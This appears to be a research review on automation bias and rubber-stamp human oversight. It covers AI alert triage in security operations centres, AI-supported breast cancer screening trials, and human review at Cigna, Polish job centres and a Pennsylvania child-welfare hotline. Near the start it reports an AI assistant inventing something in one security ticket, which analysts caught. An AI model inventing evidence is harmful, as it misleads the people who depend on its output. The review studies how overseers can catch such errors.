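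The researchers coded all 108 tickets and recorded no other invention, so the analysts caught the only one known to have occurred. But one case is very little evidence of how well analysts catch inventions. They also seldom asked the kind of question that exposed this one. In 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent the assistant no message after their opening request, and the researchers recorded only one request for it to explain its method or source. The interface displayed every lookup, so analysts could have checked without asking, but the paper doesn't report how often they looked.

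A larger problem is that no independent expert checked whether the verdicts were correct, so the 72 agreements may include mistakes that analysts accepted. If the assistant had called an attack benign and the analyst had agreed, the researchers would have counted the ticket as a successful use of the tool. The analysts also saw the draft before writing their own reports, so there is no record of what they would have concluded without it.

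The study was also too small to show much about missed attacks. If real threats were as rare among the 38 "benign" drafts as among the closed cases in the hypothetical SOC, there would be about a 2% chance that any of the 38 was a real threat. The assistant may well have been right every time, in which case the analysts had no missed attack to find. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

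The conditions also favoured caution, because the analysts were experienced volunteers using an experimental tool at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues note that trust might change if management formally approved the tool, which they called the Companion. Towards the end, one analyst told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". The same analyst said that it took over the boring procedural work and left more time to go into depth, which is the benefit that AI triage promises. The researchers estimate, largely from what the analysts reported, that the three main users saved 30% to 50% of their time, but they did not measure whether anyone investigated more deeply as a result.

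Studies in this field often measure success by whether people willingly use a tool. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral researchers in a multinational company's SOC for six months and developed AI tools with its staff. The analysts were sceptical at first but came to use the tools on a sustained basis. This is good evidence that they found the tools helpful, but people can find a tool helpful because it spares them from checking.

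### When analysts choose what to ask

Analysts behave differently when AI responds only when asked. From May 2023 to March 2024, 45 volunteers at the security company eSentire could consult GPT-4 through a browser. The model had no access to the company's systems, so they pasted in whatever they wanted to ask about. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 3,090 usable queries.

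In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command did. In another 22%, they asked for help with writing, often in the form of "make this better". They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves.

When analysts asked what a command did, the model often also inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so they could receive something close to a verdict without asking for one. The researchers had no data on whether the model's answers were accurate or whether analysts made better decisions with them. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked on the study, plans a follow-up using two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

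The results fit reasonably well with the preference against mixed handling in Tilbury and Flowerday's 2025 survey. Analysts may dislike sharing a decision with a machine but welcome its help with the work beforehand. The university analysts also kept the assistant's evidence more often than its judgement.

Analysts may not show the same independence under AI triage. The eSentire analysts had to decide to consult the model and then think of a question, and both steps required them to engage with the evidence. A triage system attaches a verdict to every alert before anyone has looked at it, so analysts get its answer to "is this malicious?" even if they would never have asked.

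### The risk practitioners fear most

Practitioners are more worried than these studies of everyday use might suggest. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations. All worked in SOCs and had used language models, and they included analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test a company's defences by attacking them. The researchers asked them to rate five risks: invented output, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews.

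The participants' main reason was that over-reliance could let a real attack through. An analyst can discard a false alarm after looking at it, but a missed attack may leave an intruder inside the network. One security chief said, "You don't get a second chance to patch the mistake." Over-reliance also makes the model's other faults more dangerous, because invented evidence does much more harm when nobody checks it.

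Most participants blamed over-reliance on people and their working conditions more than on the technology. Thurner and colleagues sorted their explanations into seven causes.

| Cause | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust the machine's suggestions more than senior analysts do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens people's ability to check independently |
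| Normalisation | Growing trust gradually becomes uncritical acceptance |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept the output as a shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less energy for critical thought |
| Presentation bias | A wrong explanation can still be coherent and persuasive |
| Identification | Analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with a machine |

These causes overlap with the three harms described earlier. Normalisation is close to complacency, persuasive explanations encourage automation bias, and extreme time pressure produces rubber-stamping. Familiarisation, as the participants described it, also involves some loss of skill. But the list is informed opinion, and the interviews can't show how much each cause contributes.

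One SOC manager described how checking might disappear without anyone deciding to stop it. People find that a language model works in their private lives, then start using it on the job, where it also does well. At some point "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They skip it again the next time, and eventually the model is making decisions that nobody formally assigned to it.

This account is plausible partly because an analyst who skips a review misses any errors that might have prompted her to check the next output, so the model's record appears to improve. But Thurner and colleagues classify the manager's concern as something participants anticipated, not something they had seen happen. The more direct evidence is that a few participants admitted they didn't always verify the output themselves.

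The researchers also included over-reliance in the list of risks, and acknowledge that presenting well-known dangers may have made them more prominent in respondents' minds. They recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, mostly in Western Europe. The ratings therefore show that many experienced practitioners take the problem seriously, but are weak evidence of how common it is.

A majority of participants wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final decision to people. This would make sense if people examined every alarm with equal care, but too many false alarms may lead analysts to dismiss a model's warnings, which is the problem SOCs had before they adopted AI. The university assistant already erred towards false alarms, and analysts downgraded 34 of its 70 "uncertain" and "malicious" verdicts. Similarly, a model used by one of Thurner and colleagues'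 participants kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft.

Participants also disagreed about who should use these tools. Some argued that only experts can reliably recognise a model's errors, while others thought the models were most useful to junior staff. If both are right, junior staff benefit most from the models but are least able to recognise their errors.

### What the experiments have tested

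*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports two small experiments in which the experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could find out whether people followed bad advice. In one, 34 people judged whether emails were attempts to steal information. In the other, 24 people judged whether samples of network traffic came from an intrusion. Each person judged half of the cases alone and half with an AI assistant.

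The assistant helped in both tasks, though the improvement with emails was small. In the intrusion task, sensitivity rose from 59% when people worked alone to 75% when they worked with the assistant. The assistant alone had a sensitivity of 50%, so people and the assistant together found more intrusions than either did separately. However, participants always did the intrusion cases alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

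People changed a wrong answer to match correct AI advice in 28 cases. In another eight, they abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice, and in 14 they kept a wrong answer even though the AI was right. The eight harmful changes are more worrying than they first appear, because people had relatively few opportunities to be misled. The AI was wrong in 9% of its responses in the email task and 13% in the intrusion task.

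In the email task, participants were also significantly more likely to follow the assistant's advice when it sounded definite. One said afterwards that the AI had persuaded them to change their mind "easily". Confident wording is a poor guide to accuracy, so this is a clear example of automation bias arising even when a person has looked at the evidence.

These findings apply only loosely to SOCs. None of the participants was a professional security analyst, and the people in the intrusion task had never done such work. Each person judged only six emails or four traffic samples, half of them with AI, which is far too few for anyone to become complacent. The email assistant ran on a small version of Llama 2 and the intrusion assistant on GPT-4, both several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which would reduce harmful changes, but they may be more persuasive when they are wrong.

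The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to investigate two simulated incidents either by hand or with an AI tool from Dropzone AI. The AI group finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

It was also more accurate, though it is unclear by how much. The association's press release puts the improvement at 22% in one scenario and 29% in the other. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% against 86% and 85% against 81%, which imply much smaller gains. Dropzone AI supported the project, although the association says the company had no influence over its content.

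The study covered alerts in which people had to "validate a malicious finding", according to the report's authors, quoted in Virtualization Review. The results are therefore little evidence of whether analysts would catch an attack that the AI had dismissed. Virtualization Review interprets the two groups' similar confidence as a sign that the AI users had not over-relied on the tool. But if the tool was right, people who simply accepted its answers would also have scored well and felt confident.

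The way an AI explains its recommendations may affect how critically people read them. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Participants were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence level, 71% when they saw a short written rationale, 78% when they saw what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82% when they saw a confidence score with further reasoning that they could open.

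Participants decided fastest with the written rationales, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. This is a concern because language models produce fluent prose more readily than anything else. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did not include a group without AI or report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether better explanations helped people reject bad advice or merely made them more willing to follow good advice.

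None of these experiments deliberately gave professional analysts wrong AI verdicts and counted how many the analysts accepted. Thurner and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which senior and junior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model whose output the researchers would vary. To test AI triage, the wrong verdicts would have to include real attacks that the AI had labelled "benign". These errors would also have to be rare and follow a long run of correct verdicts, because complacency takes time to develop.

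Such an experiment would need a second group of analysts to judge the same alerts without AI, because unaided analysts also make mistakes, as Moosmann and colleagues' test showed. If analysts accepted a wrong "benign" verdict, researchers could attribute the error to the AI only if the unaided group was more likely to recognise the attack.

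## What happens when AI sorts medical scans for human readers?

Breast screening has a record of many of the cancers that people and machines both missed, while the SOC studies have no such record of missed threats. If a radiologist clears a mammogram (a breast X-ray) from a woman who has cancer, the tumour may cause symptoms before her next screening, and a cancer registry will then record it. Doctors call this an interval cancer.

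Large studies in Sweden and Germany found that radiologists working with AI detected more cancers. In Sweden they also did far less work, with no sign of an increase in interval cancers. Smaller experiments found that radiologists do much worse when the AI's advice is wrong. These results are compatible because the large studies measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, which can improve even if the radiologists contribute less.

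### How the Swedish trial sorted scans

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second reader finds some cancers the first missed. Many countries have too few radiologists to continue this. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need only one reader.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned women, after their X-rays, to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious areas,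 which radiologists consulted only after reading the scan without them. Under the protocol, they were to call a woman back for further tests if her scan was among the riskiest 1%, unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

A radiologist therefore read every scan, and the AI only decided whether a second one would. This is milder than triage in a SOC, where software may close an alert that nobody has seen. But the only reader of a low-scoring scan was in much the same position as an analyst reviewing an alert labelled "probably harmless".

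The table shows how the scores divided the scans in the trial's interim analysis, leaving out 306 scans that the program could not score.

| Risk score | Readers | Scans | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Only 7% of the scans scored 10, but they contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. The low-scoring scans may have contained other cancers that their single reader missed, which the table would not show.

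The trial's designers expected the scores to bias radiologists and wanted to use that bias. In signal detection terms, a low score should raise a radiologist's criterion, which prevents false alarms, and a high score should lower it, which prevents misses. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that triage may also shift her criterion without her noticing, because it changes the share of cancers among the scans she reads. The drawback is that a low score also makes her more likely to dismiss a cancer, as in the low-prevalence effect.

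### More cancers from fewer readings

The MASAI trial enrolled nearly 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the detection rates for the full trial.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
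|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. In the interim analysis, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other group. Lång and colleagues estimate that one radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would have needed 4.6 months to do the extra readings.

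The trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it is unclear whether AI prevented any.

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found either at screening or in the interval afterwards. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which suggests that most of the additional cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have had tumours that would never have harmed them (overdiagnosis). An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the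 more hopeful interpretation, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But as Sánchez notes, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

Even so, this record is much better than that of earlier software. Conventional computer-aided detection also marked suspicious areas on mammograms, but it increased false alarms and costs. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which it increased detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, without a matching increase in invasive ones. They conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

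Before each session in the trial, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the control group. The same 16 radiologists therefore kept reading without AI throughout the trial, which may have preserved both their skill and their habit of examining scans for themselves. A hospital that used AI for every scan would lose that protection. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time.

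### "Normal" tags and late warnings in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The researchers on the study, known as PRAIM, include staff of Vara, which makes the AI software.

In the German programme, two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses it. Vara's software tagged 57% of scans "normal" before anybody read them. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed the radiologist nothing about these until she had given her own verdict. If she had judged such a scan harmless, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she could keep her verdict or change it.

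Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer or their usual one. Some read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. This put too many easy scans in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by giving most weight to scans that had a similar chance of being read in either viewer. After this correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and recalled slightly fewer women. The correction is less reliable than random assignment, but MASAI also found a higher cancer detection rate with AI.

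Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings about scans they had just dismissed. They changed their verdict in 1,077 cases (48%), and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer, 12% of all the women diagnosed in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues believe radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught a few. The 48% acceptance rate suggests that radiologists neither automatically followed the warnings nor routinely ignored them. But like any override rate, it doesn't show whether they chose well, and nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings concerned real cancers.

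The "normal" tag may also have led radiologists to hurry. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag and 30 seconds on scans the software left unclassified. The viewer encouraged speed by listing the tagged scans so that radiologists could read them one after another. However, these scans were presumably easier to read anyway, and the researchers could not time radiologists who worked without the AI viewer.

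In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged scans, or 13 per 100,000. When neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 in 107,164 tagged scans, or 23 per 100,000. At that higher rate, radiologists would have found 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20.

This is consistent with the tag making radiologists less watchful, but it is weak evidence. With so few cancers, chance alone could produce a gap of this size about one time in 20. Radiologists may also have moved to the older viewer when a tagged scan looked odd. They sent about 5% of tagged scans for group discussion whether or not they used AI, so they were not simply approving every scan the software tagged as normal. Even if the loss was real, 16 missed cancers are few compared with the 204 that radiologists found after a warning.

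Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had closed all the scans it tagged "normal" by itself. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The tagged scans made up more than half of those in the AI group, and radiologists found 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers in them. Either the tags were nearly always right, or radiologists overlooked many of the cancers that the software had also missed. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years, and counting the interval cancers after a "normal" tag should help them determine which explanation is right.

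### What radiologists do when the advice is wrong

In ordinary screening, the software makes too few mistakes for researchers to learn much about how people respond to them, so experimenters introduce mistakes deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

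| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists resist AI bias, but not enough. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, but it included only five radiologists.

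The experiment compared readings made with correct advice and readings made with wrong advice, but included none made without advice. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone, and their unaided accuracy probably lay between the two columns. Other studies have the same weakness. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including any the trainee would have given anyway.

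In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial program. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers (about ten) when working alone and 39% (five or six) when using the program.

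These cancers are the closest medical equivalent to a real attack among closed alerts, because the software gave no sign that anything was wrong. Skitka's students also did badly when their aid failed to alert them to an event.

However, the readers did not always follow the program. On 14 harmless cases that it falsely flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, a healthy breast in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. Only two did so after seeing the program's marks, which carried suspicion scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the researchers classified the marks as false alarms.

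Readers seem to have demanded more evidence in the second round, with AI, which would explain why they found fewer cancers and also raised fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. On the cancers that the program missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, a small change compared with the fall in detection, so they may have looked at much the same things and judged them less suspicious. But everyone read without AI first, so something other than the software could also have contributed to the change.

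False alarms seem to mislead inexperienced readers most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. In Taib and colleagues' study, senior readers had no comparable protection when the software missed a cancer.

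### Faulty advice from language models

Incorrect written advice can also mislead doctors. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictional cases with optional help from a language model. For one group, the model's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in half the cases. The other group received unaltered suggestions. The physicians exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

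Physicians chose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups did. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and there were errors in half the cases, far more than a doctor would see with a current model.

People may respond to wrong advice similarly whether it comes from an AI or a human. Sánchez describes another experiment in which researchers attributed identical wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent. In MASAI's control group, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the two readings were not independent, and part of the human check was already open to this kind of influence before AI was introduced.

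### How a better result can hide weaker checking

Joint performance is how well a person and a machine do together. The person's contribution is the number of the machine's errors she corrects minus the number of its correct verdicts she overturns. Either can rise while the other falls.

Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer and the AI flags 80 of them. The totals in this table are close to the sensitivities in MASAI, but the other numbers are invented.

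| Cancers | Number | Found by readers without AI | Found by readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 80 | 62 | 74 |
| Missed by the AI | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 81 |

Readers found seven more cancers overall with AI than without it. But they found only seven of the 20 cancers that the AI missed, compared with 12 when they worked alone, and the women with those cancers depended entirely on the reader. If readers had still found 12, the total with AI would have been 86.

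More generally, AI increases the number of cancers found when

(1 − *f*) × *g* > *f* × *h*,

where *f* is the share of cancers that the AI misses, *g* is the improvement in readers' detection of the cancers it flags, and *h* is the decline in their detection of those it misses. In the example, *g* is 15 percentage points and *h* is 25, so AI helps as long as it misses fewer than 37.5% of cancers. Taib and colleagues needed enough errors to study, so they chose a set of cases in which the program missed 35% of the cancers. Their experiment is informative about *h*, but a screening programme with the same *h* could still benefit greatly if its software missed far fewer cancers.

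Better software makes *f* smaller, so joint performance can keep improving even while *h* grows. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The update therefore helped mainly with cancers that radiologists could already find, and left many that neither they nor the software had recognised.

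*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them from women with cancer, and were more accurate with AI. They also spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Searching this way is efficient if the AI has flagged the right area, but it reduces the chance of finding a cancer elsewhere.

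A person working with an AI model can do worse than the model alone. Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians failed to benefit from the model.

### What a trial would have to measure

To isolate the radiologists' contribution, researchers need to compare what the AI would have decided alone with what radiologists decide with and without seeing its output. They also need to know which women had cancer, including those whom the AI and all the radiologists cleared.

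MASAI provides only part of this evidence. The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's scans, so they could not tell how often radiologists without AI found the cancers it would have scored low. They planned to store the trial's images for later analysis, so the AI could still score the control scans. But low-scoring scans had one reader in the AI group and two in the control group, so comparing them would not separate the effect of seeing a low score from the effect of having one fewer reader.

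In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists could not see the AI's results, and the AI could send a scan for group discussion by itself, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The study shows which cancers the radiologists and the AI each found independently, but not how the radiologists would have behaved if they had seen its results.

A trial to test this would have the AI score every scan, then show or hide the score at random, with the same number of readers in both groups. Researchers would follow the women long enough to detect interval cancers. They would then compare how many cancers radiologists in each group found that the AI had missed, and how many healthy women those radiologists recalled. Both counts matter because radiologists could find more cancers by recalling more women.

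If showing the score reduced detection of those cancers from 60% to 35%, as in the example, researchers would need about 60 such cancers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If cancer were as common as in MASAI and the AI missed a fifth of cases, each group would need about 37,000 women, fewer than MASAI enrolled. Detecting a decline from 60% to 50% would take about 240,000 women per group.

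Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison after radiologists had worked with AI for several years. Eisemann and colleagues note that their data come from an early period, when radiologists were still learning to use the software. If radiologists later found fewer cancers only when they could see the score, that would suggest they were relying on it too much. If they also found fewer when the score was hidden, they might be losing their skill at reading scans. The most direct medical evidence for this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy.

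## When does human review of automated decisions become a rubber stamp?

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI can look at the scan and say so, but many people who review automated decisions have only seconds per case, see only what the machine saw, or must explain every disagreement. Records from an American insurer and from Polish job centres show that human review can amount to very little under such conditions. Records from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, however, show reviewers responding to a machine's errors. The contrast suggests that rubber-stamping depends heavily on how an organisation sets up the work.

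### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") that checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment justified. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, Cigna can pay automatically. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

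*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described internal records of this review. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about five years of full-time work. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who added that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

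According to former employees, Cigna's PxDx process never involved opening a patient's file, and the company sent medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. These doctors therefore did not start out checking files and gradually stop as they came to trust the software.

The reason was largely financial. An ordinary medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests on the list, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the scheme made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on each claim.

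Cigna was also unlikely to learn of many mistakes, since it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. His case shows how two human reviews can fail to catch an unsuitable rule, but we can't tell from ProPublica's records how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

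### Cigna's defence and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care when it reviewed their claims. Its fullest reply is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases. There, Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It said they would reverse the denial on appeal if a patient showed that the service was necessary. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

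A doctor's review can be a rubber stamp even when the resulting denial is correct. Cigna may be right that most of the denials followed its policies, and if the only question is whether a diagnosis appears on a list, a doctor can add little to the software's answer. But her signature is then hardly a medical judgement, and a rule requiring a doctor's review presumably exists because some patients have good reasons for a test that the list doesn't mention.

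Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified which terms of their insurance plans entitled them to payment. It also found that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. But the court let other plaintiffs argue that Cigna had broken its promise to have a medical director decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that doctors did decide because they operated the system, but the judge refused to read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

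In this ruling, the court interpreted the plan on the assumption that the patients' allegations are true, but it has not yet decided whether they are. In a *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to finish arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can cover other affected patients. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

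### Why Polish clerks seldom changed a profile

Clerks in Poland's job centres met the unemployed people they were classifying, but rarely changed the classification the software proposed. From 2014 to 2019, the software sorted people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Profile II gave access to the widest range of training and subsidised work, while people in profile III could apply for very little. A clerk interviewed each person and chose answers from fixed lists. The software combined these answers with details such as age and education, scored each answer from 0 to 8, and proposed a profile.

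According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the designers of a system for profiling unemployed people intended its output as advice, and the clerk had the final say. Yet clerks changed fewer than 4% of the proposed profiles (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, 2022).

GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called the software useless in their everyday work, so blind faith in it can't fully explain rubber-stamping. Clerks had to justify changing a proposed profile, but not accepting it. The software also hid its formula, so they couldn't easily show which answer had produced a bad result. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how clerks supervised it. It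 notes that earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limitations.

The 4% figure also understates how much clerks influenced the results. Some treated the computer as the final authority, but others adjusted the profile to suit the person in front of them. A clerk who thought a man belonged in profile II could select answers that put him there, and her decision would then count as agreement with the software. An override rate proves little on its own, and this one excludes any disagreement that clerks expressed before the software assigned a profile.

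Even conscientious clerks could not have corrected the system's main fault. Internal ministry documents show that officials tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, largely to divide a limited budget. They did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work. HIIG reports that in practice 2% of people ended up in profile I and 33% in profile III. A clerk could tell that someone needed training, but her decision in one case would not change the formula for everyone else.

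The scheme ended because of a legal challenge. In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, the Polish Commissioner for Human Rights objected that the law allowed officials to use personal data without adequate safeguards. The tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules were unconstitutional because parliament should have specified in the statute itself what data the system could use. The government abandoned profiling the following year. The tribunal's objection was procedural, so its ruling isn't evidence of whether the profiles were accurate or the clerks' review was adequate.

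### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence that reviewers can do better. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses county administrative records to predict a child's risk of serious problems later, such as removal from home. The screener sees the prediction as a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

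After the launch, a fault caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this as a natural experiment, recalculating what each score should have been and comparing it with the score shown and the screener's decision.

Screeners changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This pattern separates discerning reviewers from those who override at random, and the Cigna and Polish records can't show whether reviewers there did the same.

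The researchers attribute this to other information the screeners had. Screeners heard the caller's account and could look up much of the family history that the score was supposed to summarise. Suppose the records show several recent investigations, but the software fails to count them and displays a 4. A screener who has read the records has good reason to distrust the score, even if she doesn't know about the fault.

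A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, but the correct score could also have been a poor prediction, so the study doesn't establish that the screeners' decisions made children safer. The screeners also went along with some of the wrong scores. And they may have been better at noticing a score that contradicted the records than they would be at noticing that the records were misleading.

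### What differed between the three cases?

| | Cigna | Polish job centres | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average (disputed by Cigna) | An interview | A call and a search of records |
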